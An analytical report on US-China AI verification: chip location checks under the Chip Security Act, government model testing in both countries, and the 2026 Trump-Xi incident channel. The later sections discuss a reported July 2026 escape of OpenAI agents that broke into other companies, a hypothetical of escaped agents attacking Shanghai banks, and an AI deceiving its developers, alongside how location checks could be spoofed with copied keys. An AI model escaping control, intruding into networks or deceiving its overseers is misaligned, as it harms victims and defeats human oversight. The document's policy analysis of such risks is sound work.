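David Sacks had sounded less worried that June, when he called AI chips easy to keep track of. He said that people talk about them as if they would fit in a briefcase, when they sit in server racks eight feet tall that weigh two tons. He was right that anyone who visits a data centre can count its racks. But his argument assumes that someone is allowed in, and smugglers can move single servers, which two people can lift. Jensen Huang of Nvidia acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that computers containing the company's chips are being smuggled into China. (Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department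 moves to close AI chip loophole*, had called Huang Nvidia's former chief executive in mid-November, but the company's announcement of 30 November still gives him the title.)

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The Senate version would have required location verification in exported chips within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. It would also have required the Commerce Department to study "workload verification", meaning checks on what a chip is computing. Those checks are much closer than location checks to what an AI treaty would need.

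The House version became looser. Huizenga's June *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) gives Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. Commerce could accept timing a chip's replies, periodic audits at the customer's site, or a statement from an American company that it still controls the chips. The text doesn't mention workload verification. Rehman (2026), who admits to having no legal background, fairly points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that if audits are only "periodic", a company that knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence before they arrive.

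Under Huizenga's text, Commerce could also keep a record of where each chip is and who uses it, and companies might have to report failed checks and signs of tampering. None of this applies to chips inside the United States.

BIS would run the scheme but seems to have said little about it publicly. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huizenga credits the administration with technical help on the bill. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), which drew on information from BIS, estimates that the agency would need the equivalent of ten more employees, costing $12 million through 2031. That is a small sum for keeping a record of the world's exported AI chips, though companies would do much of the work.

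The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. His was the last approval congressional leaders needed. They had not yet published the final text, so it may differ in detail from Huizenga's version.

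In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's people told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to a request for comment.

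Nvidia's products support Foster's account. In December 2025 the company described optional software that can show where its chips are, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. TechSpot explains that the customer installs a program that sends data to a dashboard on Nvidia's cloud platform. The program, now called Fleet Intelligence, estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

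On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence software, so that they can prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Nvidia gave no starting date. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, about one in 200 of the frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten counted worldwide.

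### Beijing and the H20

On 31 July 2025, eight days after the White House published the Action Plan, the CAC summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Washington had just agreed to let it sell to China again. The CAC gave two reasons in its notice: American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and unnamed American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The CAC told Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors" (hidden ways into the chip) and to submit supporting evidence.

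The first objection that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) raised to Nvidia's H20 chips was an American proposal to verify where chips are. The CAC offered no evidence that any H20 had a backdoor. Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers would exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

The CAC was close to right about tracking, since Nvidia described its location software less than five months later. But customers install that software themselves and know what it does, so it isn't a backdoor. A location check also doesn't need remote shutdown, which is a separate function.

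Beijing still has some reason to fear that location checks would lead to a kill switch. Huizenga's text neither directs Commerce to require a kill switch nor forbids one. It also directs Commerce to assess ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of chips and lets it require stronger mechanisms later. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might be diverted to China. The trackers were not in the chips themselves, but the report is unlikely to have reassured Beijing.

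Chinese state media took up the accusation. *People's Daily* asked Nvidia in a commentary headline how anyone could trust the company. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, argued that the H20 was neither advanced nor safe and that Chinese buyers could simply refuse it. Both pieces carry less weight than a *People's Daily* editorial. The Foreign Ministry mostly repeated its usual complaint that Washington politicises trade and technology.

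The Chinese government's advice to buyers mattered more. In August 2025, Bloomberg reported that authorities had discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work. In September, the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

Security was probably not the only motive, because the same advice helps Chinese chip makers such as Huawei. But the two motives are hard to separate, because a government that thinks a foreign supplier can locate or disable its chips has a security reason to buy domestic ones.

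In July 2026, Senate leaders moved to put the Chip Security Act and two other bills into the defence bill, and Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Beijing was objecting to all three bills, two of which would restrict sales to China, so its objection is weak evidence of how it would answer an offer of location checks on both sides.

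When the CAC demanded evidence about the H20, it was asking an American company to prove a negative about its technology. The chip has tens of billions of transistors, and no set of documents could prove that none of them serves a hidden purpose. American officials would also be asking Chinese developers to prove a negative under a cap on training.

### What a two-way check would take

Congress wants to know whether a chip is outside China, and a few servers in Singapore, Japan and similar places are usually enough to determine that. Under an AI agreement, each government would want to know whether the other's chips were at their declared sites, which is much harder to establish. For example, the American consulate in Guangzhou is about 770 km from Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou. A server at the consulate could show only that a chip in Guiyang was somewhere within a circle covering much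 of southern China.

To locate chips precisely enough to be useful, each government would need a trusted server within a few dozen kilometres of every declared site in the other country. That is close to level 5 on the six-step scale.

| Feature | The Chip Security Act, in Huizenga's version | A version for both governments |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chips under US export controls, once they are abroad | Chips from every maker, in both countries |
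| Servers | Ones that Commerce trusts | Ones that both governments have examined, near each declared site |
| Records | Commerce keeps them | Both governments receive the same records |
| Design | Chip makers and Commerce settle it | Engineers from both countries can inspect it |
| Cheating it looks for | Chips that smugglers have moved to China | Chips missing from a declared site |

Anyone with a chip's public key, the openly shared counterpart of its secret key, can check its signature. The two governments could therefore each run a server in the same building, ping the same chips and compare results without relying on each other's equipment. Publishing the design would let Chinese engineers confirm that the program only signs numbers and times replies, though they would still have to check that the chip was running the published version.

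The secret keys are the harder problem. When BIS looks for smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia and the inspectors are on the same side, but if American inspectors were checking Huawei chips in Guizhou, Huawei might be helping to hide them. It could keep a copy of every key and load 10,000 of them onto one ordinary server at the declared site. That server would answer each ping on time while the real chips trained a forbidden model 1,500 km away. China would have the same suspicion about Nvidia chips in Texas, since Nvidia makes the keys and is under US jurisdiction.

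Visits would solve much of this. Suppose a site declares 20,000 chips and inspectors pick 30 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If the host had moved a tenth of the chips elsewhere, the inspectors would find at least one missing about 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.9^30), provided the host couldn't bring the missing chips back before the visit or swap their labels. Between visits, the timed replies would make it harder to move the chips. To find chips that their maker had never registered, the governments would still need the production records that Choussat and Khoja want.

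American law is moving away from such an arrangement. Fleet Intelligence relies on signed self-reporting, which Nvidia supports only in its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, according to Voltgrid News. Another bill due to go into the defence package would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Washington has been licensing the H200 for China, but that chip is a generation older, and Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling it there. A trial in China would therefore have to begin with Chinese chips or with a new method for older American ones.

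China would also want to know what it would gain from location checks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that they would let BIS approve more exports, because officials would worry less about smuggling. Huizenga's text also calls for Commerce to recommend looser controls for chips with good security mechanisms. The prospect of more exports might persuade Malaysia, but it is a weak offer to China, which has been telling its companies not to buy the chips. Beijing might care more about being able to count chips in American data centres, but nobody in Washington has offered that.

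No American or Chinese official appears to have publicly proposed location checks that would apply to both countries. Sacks's argument would support such checks, since a two-ton rack is as easy to count in the United States as in China, but he was talking about American chips sold abroad.

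## What can each government already see inside its own AI companies?

Location checks can't show what developers are making with their chips. To learn that, each government would depend on what the other reported about its own companies, and a government can report only what it knows. For example, before Washington could tell Beijing that an American model had not helped testers trying to design a pathogen, the US government would need access to the model and a way to run the test.

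As of December 2026, the US government tests for more kinds of danger than China's does, mostly with the companies' permission. The Chinese government can require tests, but it mainly uses them to look for forbidden speech.

### Testing by permission in the United States

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models not yet released, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST. Developers often give CAISI models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can find out what a model can do as well as what it will do for an ordinary user.

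Companies are free to stay out. Meta had not signed by late June, when the White House was urging it to (Hale, 2026, *We hope to sign the agreement soon*). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* explains CAISI's new name and duties. The center leads only unclassified evaluations and concentrates on "demonstrable risks", examples of which include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons but not loss of control.

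Since April 2024, the Energy Department's national laboratories and its nuclear security agency, the NNSA, have tested Anthropic's models in a Top Secret setting to see whether they would help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. In mid-2026, Asia Society judged that no other part of the U.S. government had regularly run classified tests of frontier models.

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 extended classified testing to cyberattacks. According to Sheehan's *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026), he had cancelled the signing of an earlier draft, which provided for 90 days of testing before release, because he didn't want to endanger the American lead. In the signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), Trump told agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The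 director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic spying agency, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The same section of the order rules out using it to create compulsory licensing.

Agencies had until 1 August to write the detailed rules, known as the voluntary framework. A White House official said it "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the White House would not reveal its contents. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, and that nobody outside knew whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner. In September, Hale (2026)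 reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that critics had sued federal agencies over the secrecy. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents the United States from sharing models with other governments.

Publication of CAISI's own reports also became less certain. In June officials told it to pause public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story that Gizmodo summarised. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to allow publication where possible (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The pause was either short or partial, because NIST has since listed assessments of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models from the Chinese company Z.ai. All the assessments listed since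 June concern Chinese models, so the public has learned more from CAISI about China's latest models than about America's.

### How voluntary is it?

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group, and waited until July for approval to launch more widely. The Center for American Progress calls the scheme voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank much friendlier to the industry, makes the same charge in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

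Lawyers writing for Just Security argued that the president can't require approval before release without using an existing law or getting a new one from Congress. The Commerce Department did use an existing law, the one behind its export controls, against Anthropic. That law lets officials restrict who receives a model, which gives a company a strong reason to cooperate with testers. But the power to block a product is not a right to read the company's training records, and the June order doesn't create one.

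Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as the hypothetical treaty limit, and those reports would have been useful to a treaty verifier. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, and his own order contains nothing similar.

Some US states have written binding rules for AI developers. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will add yearly independent audits in 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster reports. Federal officials negotiating with China could ask the states for what they learn.

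### A compulsory test for forbidden speech

A 2023 Chinese regulation requires companies to test a generative model and register it with the CAC before offering it to the public. According to Sheehan, the developer asks the model thousands of questions on "sensitive" subjects, which range from incitement to subvert state power to age discrimination, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be "correct". Developers also screen their training data in a similar way. At first, some companies waited months for approval, and others switched to industrial AI to avoid the requirements.

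Sheehan says the regulators had only a crude understanding of algorithms when they began meeting companies in 2022, but years of designing tests and reviewing results have greatly improved it.

The pass mark shows that the test is meant to control political content rather than to detect dangerous capabilities. A model can pass with unacceptable answers to 100 of 1,000 political questions. A government may be able to tolerate that failure rate for political answers, but nobody would accept it for working instructions for a nerve agent.

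The test also measures a model's answers with its safeguards on, so a model could pass by refusing every question about weapons and still contain the knowledge. If the model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the weights, as many leading Chinese developers do, anyone with the right skills could then remove the safeguards. CAISI avoids this problem when it tests models without their safeguards.

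The 2023 regulation applies to services for the public. A Chinese company could therefore train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without registering it, as long as the company used the model only for its own research. Neither national government has published a rule requiring companies to report a large training run while it is under way.

China has no agency whose main job is to test models for cyber, biological or loss-of-control risks, according to Asia Society. TC260's 2025 safety framework mentions all three, but it is only guidance. Most of the testing expertise is in research institutions. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance also work on testing. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign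 AI safety institutes, is a network of research institutions like these and doesn't test models itself.

Asia Society sees no sign that these laboratories have the links to security agencies needed for classified tests. This is only limited evidence that China runs no such tests, because the American tests of AI models for nuclear risks began in April 2024 and the press did not report them until that November. China's security ministries or army could be running similar tests now.

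| Check | What it looks for | Who carries it out | Can a company decline? | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Cyber, biological and chemical dangers | CAISI and other agencies | Yes | Officials and the developer; CAISI publishes some |
| Energy Department tests | Help with nuclear or radiological weapons | NNSA and national laboratories | Yes | People with security clearance |
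| June 2026 order | Ability to carry out cyberattacks | Security agencies; the NSA director sets the designation | On paper, yes | Officials, and developers "as appropriate" |
| US state laws | Safety incidents; audits in Illinois from 2028 | Developers and independent auditors | No | Mostly state officials |
| CAC registration | Forbidden or harmful content | Developers, with regulators reviewing | No | Regulators; the CAC publishes the names of registered models |
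| Chinese research laboratories | Cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks | The Shanghai AI Laboratory and others | Yes | Whoever reads what they publish |

### Which results could they exchange?

The two governments agreed in 2026 to exchange testing practices, but several of the checks in the table would be hard to share. Suppose the NSA's benchmark has 100 hacking tasks and any model that solves 60 is "covered". If Chinese officials saw the tasks, they would learn which attacks worry the NSA most and, from the attacks left out, which ones it thinks it can stop. Chinese developers could also train their models on the tasks, making the scores meaningless. If the NSA shared only a score, say 74, Chinese officials could not judge it.

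Confidentiality is another obstacle. When the government gets access to a model under the June order, intellectual property protections and limits on disclosure apply, so officials would probably need the developer's consent to pass anything to Beijing.

Beijing may not want to share the questions in the Chinese test, because they show what the Communist Party doesn't want people to discuss. American officials would have little use for the scores anyway, since a model's answers about Tiananmen Square don't show whether it can write malware. The list of registered models is more useful, because a verifier could compare the companies on it with the data centres that satellites find.

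Biological tests are somewhere in between. The answer key to a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen is partly a recipe for making one. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, accepts that testing for a dangerous ability can be close to building it, and suggests weighing how much safer a technique makes models against how much more capable it makes them. He would share a technique even with an adversary if it made models 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Where the details are too risky to share, officials could discuss the general approach.

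Some of that exchange can happen without diplomacy. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much better people do a task with AI than without it. A typical study would give one group of biology students a model, let another group use the internet, and compare the two groups' laboratory plans. Chinese scientists can read the guide and comment on it without anyone having to publish those plans.

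Methods developed in secret work can also be shared. The NNSA and Anthropic used what they learned to build software that flags dangerous nuclear questions, and they are sharing the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

Actual results would be easiest to exchange for open-weight models. CAISI didn't need Beijing's consent to test DeepSeek V4 Pro, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* reports that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. Both governments could run the same test on the same published model and compare their scores. Any difference would come from their methods, and neither would have disclosed a company's secrets. This would be a modest form of level 4, but it would reveal nothing about unreleased models, which would probably matter most for a treaty.

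### Missing institutions or missing trust?

Asia Society argues that neither country has a body with both the skill to test frontier models and the authority to act on the results, a problem it calls the "expertise-authority gap". In the US, CAISI has the skill but can't block a release. The NSA has the authority, but its expertise is in cyber operations and wouldn't cover a model that escapes its developer's control. In China, the CAC can stop a model but specialises in content, while the scientists who study frontier risks have no formal power. If this is right, the two countries' leaders could agree to testing that nobody is able to carry out.

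American politics makes the gap harder to close. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, David Sacks warned in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that an "FDA for AI", a body like the agency that approves medicines, could make the United States lose its lead, which he put at only six to nine months.

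Asia Society accepts that mistrust and competition are fundamental, and there is good evidence that they matter more than CAISI's lack of authority. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and UK AISI published the findings. That lack of authority didn't prevent the work, because the two governments trust each other. Washington also found the authority to restrict Fable within days once it wanted to.

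In arms control, too, an inspection agency has followed an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, in December 1987. The United States set up its inspection agency the next month, and inspections began in July 1988.

But a missile inspector mostly needs to count and measure, while Chinese regulators took years to understand the companies they supervise. If the two governments waited for a treaty before training people to test for loss of control, the first inspectors might not know what to look for. The lack of institutions is therefore a serious obstacle to exchanging methods at level 3, and would make any later inspections less useful. It doesn't explain why neither government has offered the other its companies' results.

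Sheehan thinks trust between the two countries is "both unrealistic and unnecessary" for an exchange of methods. American officials can't just take a Chinese official's word that China tests for some risk, but after a few hours of detailed questions they can usually tell whether anyone has thought seriously about it. Such questioning would not verify a limit on training, because a competent official could still lie about the number of operations.

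## What did the 2026 meetings between Trump and Xi agree on AI?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 before the end of November, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. Their strongest written promise was a channel through which each government can tell the other about AI incidents, which is level 2 on the six-step scale. American officials have described more than that, including an understanding about humans in military decisions that doesn't appear in China's account.

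### Beijing, May: the "protocol"

Trump visited China in mid-May, the first visit by a US president since 2017. Lawder reported that Bessent told CNBC the two countries would set up a "protocol" to keep the most powerful AI models away from non-state actors such as terrorists and criminal gangs.

The two governments can easily share that aim because it targets neither of them, but in practice it would require much more of China. American companies usually keep their best models on their own servers and can cut off a suspicious customer. Many leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which nobody can recall once others have copied them. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) points out that China also uses open models to win friends abroad. An effective protocol would probably have to restrict those models.

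Neither government seems to have published the text of the protocol. The White House's fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), dated 17 May, doesn't mention AI. An American official had announced the plan on television, but only the Chinese government put it in writing, listing an AI dialogue among the outcomes. The White House may have been writing for a different audience, since the fact sheet's full title promises results for "American Workers, Farmers, and Industry". In any case, a plan to talk is level 1.

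Reuters reported on 21 July that the two sides were preparing an AI dialogue, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was pulling ahead, particularly after Beijing had signed up 28 partner countries at its Shanghai conference. Bessent had attributed Beijing's interest to the American lead. When each public hears that the other side wants talks out of weakness, both governments can easily agree to talk but will find it awkward to make concessions.

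### New York, 20 September: an offer without chips

Four days before the leaders met in Washington, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent told reporters it was very important to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. He presented the idea as a way to communicate, not as a treaty.

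Greer said that the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing most wanted to reopen. Stanciuc also cites a Nikkei report that the Americans meant to raise cyberattacks carried out by AI and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Sharing this information would have put Chinese and American companies in direct contact. If the Americans proposed it, the texts that the two governments published a week later did not include it.

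Li called the talks "not bad". The official Chinese readout, which China Daily carried as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI, recording that the teams held "dialogues on AI-related issues". The readout leaves out the American proposal.

The same refusal had hurt the 2024 Geneva talks, which covered only AI, but this time Beijing accepted the American proposal within a week. It probably helped that He Lifeng was also negotiating tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods and an extension of the trade truce, so he could return with gains on trade.

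### Washington, 24–25 September: two texts

Early on the day of the summit, Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", the Associated Press reported in *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (Naharnet, 2026). He added, "That is China's position also. Our guardrail is the DOJ!" The Justice Department (DOJ) can prosecute people who have already broken American law, but it can't tell Beijing what is happening in American laboratories and has no authority over Chinese ones.

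In *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi says the two countries can continue their dialogue and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and that AI "must be kept under human control". The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described Xi as urging safeguards that day and Trump as resisting them.

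Still, Trump was partly right about China. Xi did not ask for a limit on how large or capable a model may be, and ten days earlier his Foreign Ministry had criticised calls for a slowdown. "Human control" can mean anything from an off switch to a ban on certain kinds of research. Both leaders could therefore leave without accepting a limit, although only Trump said he wanted that.

The White House published its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its clause on AI in full. China's version is the seventh of eight points in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

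| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |
| Next session | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
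| Incidents | "A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, with "AI" for "SI" |
| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | No such agreement, and "AI" throughout |
| Testing, limits or inspections | Nothing in the clause on AI | Nothing |

The two sides' wording is so close that they must have negotiated it, so it is the best evidence of what they agreed on AI in 2026. The differences over "established" and "by November" are small and could come from translation.

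The difference over the name is larger. According to the White House, Trump and Xi agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Beijing never mentioned this and kept writing "AI", both in this text and in its account of the next summit. Xi may have only politely acknowledged something Trump said, but the Chinese government did not do what the White House said the leaders had agreed to do.

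The name could also affect what the channel covers. Neither government has published a definition of "SI". It may be only a new word for AI, but someone who takes it literally could argue that the channel covers only systems smarter than people, and that a much simpler program that shuts down a power station isn't an "SI incident".

Another change of wording favoured China. In May the White House based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". In September both governments wrote "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and Wang Yi ties "respect" to sovereignty. By November Bessent was speaking of "balance and reciprocity". Each government seems to emphasise the words it can use later, and an official who wanted to turn away an inspector could cite "respect" more easily than "fairness" or "reciprocity".

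The dialogue is at level 1. It is an exchange of views on risks and benefits, roughly like the one the two governments had in Geneva, and neither has to describe how it tests anything. The channel is at level 2, though the governments agreed only to set it up. The Chinese text also mentions a separate plan for the two militaries to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but does not connect it to AI.

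ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. It also quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the working groups and crisis mechanisms as an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The two judgements are compatible, because a channel could outlast good relations between the two leaders but would first need staff and rules.

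### What would happen when something went wrong?

Neither government has published the channel's rules. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) noted the day after Xi's visit that nobody knew which incidents would count or what notice each side would give. More than seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that officials had also not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The public knows only that the Americans had national security events in mind and that Bessent wants each side to be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models.

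The July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents, which broke into at least two other companies, would have been a good test of the channel if it had already existed.

OpenAI's own staff would have been the first to know. No federal law requires developers to report such an accident to Washington, though California requires them to report it to the state. The channel therefore depends on a company noticing the accident and deciding to tell the federal government. A Chinese developer would be in a similar position. Beijing can put more pressure on its companies, but engineers who expect punishment have a reason to stay quiet until they are sure something has gone wrong.

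American officials would then have to judge whether the escape was a national security event. If both victims were American firms, the officials could reasonably call it a domestic crime and leave it to the FBI. Chinese officials would still want to know, because a laboratory had lost control of agents that can break into companies, and the next victims might be in China. But the government of the country where the incident happens decides alone whether it counts, even if the other government might need the warning.

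Open-weight models make this worse. If criminals in a third country download a Chinese model and use it to attack hospitals, its developer can't see what they are doing and may learn of the attack from the news, so Beijing would have nothing to report.

If Washington did decide to send a warning, a useful one would include what the agents can do, how they got out, whether any copies are still running, and what traces they leave in a network, so that Chinese defenders could look for them. A message saying only that a US company had an incident that is now under control would keep the promise but be almost useless. Much of the useful information is sensitive, because the method of escape might help the next agent or attacker, and a competitor would learn how good the model is from a list of the agents' abilities.

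Nuclear safety offers a stricter model. After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, Moscow made no public announcement until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. That September, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which the United States and China both later joined. Under it, a country whose accident could spread radiation across a border has to report when and where it happened, the type of facility, the likely cause and what escaped. If an affected country asks for more information, the reporting country has to answer promptly.

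The published texts on the AI channel include no such list and no duty to answer questions. If Chinese officials asked to see the logs of the escape, the Americans could refuse or not answer. China refused a request on another line in February 2023, when the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

Finally, a government might send nothing. That would break no published rule, and the other side might never find out. Sweden detected the Chernobyl accident because radiation crosses borders. An AI that breaks into foreign networks also leaves evidence abroad, but one that deceives its developers inside a single laboratory does not.

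A year without accident reports on the channel would be hard to interpret. Suppose American analysts think there is a 50 percent chance that some Chinese developer will have a serious accident this year. If Beijing reports nine accidents in ten, a year of silence lowers the chance that there was one to about 9 percent (0.05 ÷ 0.55). If Beijing reports only one in ten, the chance is still about 47 percent (0.45 ÷ 0.95). The analysts would therefore need to know how honest the reporting is, and they would have to find that out from satellites, spies, talkative employees or inspectors rather than from the channel.

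The channel rests entirely on self-reporting. Its main use is to keep an accident from looking like an attack, rather than to verify an agreement. If escaped American AI agents started breaking into banks in Shanghai, for example, Chinese investigators could trace the intrusion to servers in Virginia and easily mistake it for an NSA operation. An early call from Washington might stop China from retaliating. Both governments have a strong reason to use the channel in such cases, because the other side will notice the incident anyway.

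Even then, Beijing would have to decide whether to believe the caller. A government that had ordered the attack could also blame a runaway model, and the channel would make that excuse more convenient. American officials would need to prove their claim, for example by giving the Chinese the addresses of the servers so they could watch the traffic stop, or by showing them part of the laboratory's logs. That would go some way towards level 4. A hotline that started as a substitute for verification might therefore end up needing a little of it, and the two governments would have to do it during a crisis without having practised.

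### Bessent's speech and the missing session

Bessent went further on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to tell each other how they test advanced models ahead of release, and to share ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent a "misunderstanding between our two systems".

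This is the clearest public statement by a senior Trump administration official in favour of level 3, an exchange of testing methods. He was reading from a text, so he can't have improvised it. His mention of testing before release is also new, since both September texts cover only views on risks and benefits.

Bessent was only forecasting the exchange, which would cover how to test models, not how any model scored. In the same speech, he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences over AI.

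The two governments had promised another session of the dialogue for November. Both called it the "next" exchange, which implies they counted the New York talks as the first, as Roytburg does. On 17 November EconoTimes still described the session as due. By early December neither government seems to have announced that a separate session took place.

The most likely explanation is that the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen took the place of the session. The South Korean news agency Yonhap, in a report carried by The Korea Times, had guessed in September that the "next exchange" meant that meeting, and Bessent said the summit would "advance" the dialogue. The experts may also have met without publicity, but they have published nothing that would show whether they exchanged any testing methods. So far, the exchange is a level 3 plan that only one government has described.

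### Shenzhen, 19 November: guardrails without a definition

Trump and Xi met again on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. This time the two governments published no matching clauses on AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives China's account. Most of the American account comes from spoken remarks by Trump and Bessent.

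| Subject | American accounts | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Trump said the two sides had agreed that some were needed | Nothing |
| Military decisions | Bessent said humans would always take part | Nothing |
| Risk in general | Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation | Xi wanted to "guard against safety risks" |
| Human control | Bessent applied it to military action | Xi wanted AI "always" under it |
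| Name of the technology | "SI" | "AI" |
| What comes next | A fourth meeting, in Miami | An "action plan" for the relationship as a whole |

*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi had discussed super intelligence with strong interest, but that he did not define the term. The commentator Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes "joint guardrails" rather than "minimum guardrails" and also found no details. BigGo Finance aggregates other outlets' news, so its exact wording deserves little weight, but the two accounts agree on the main point.

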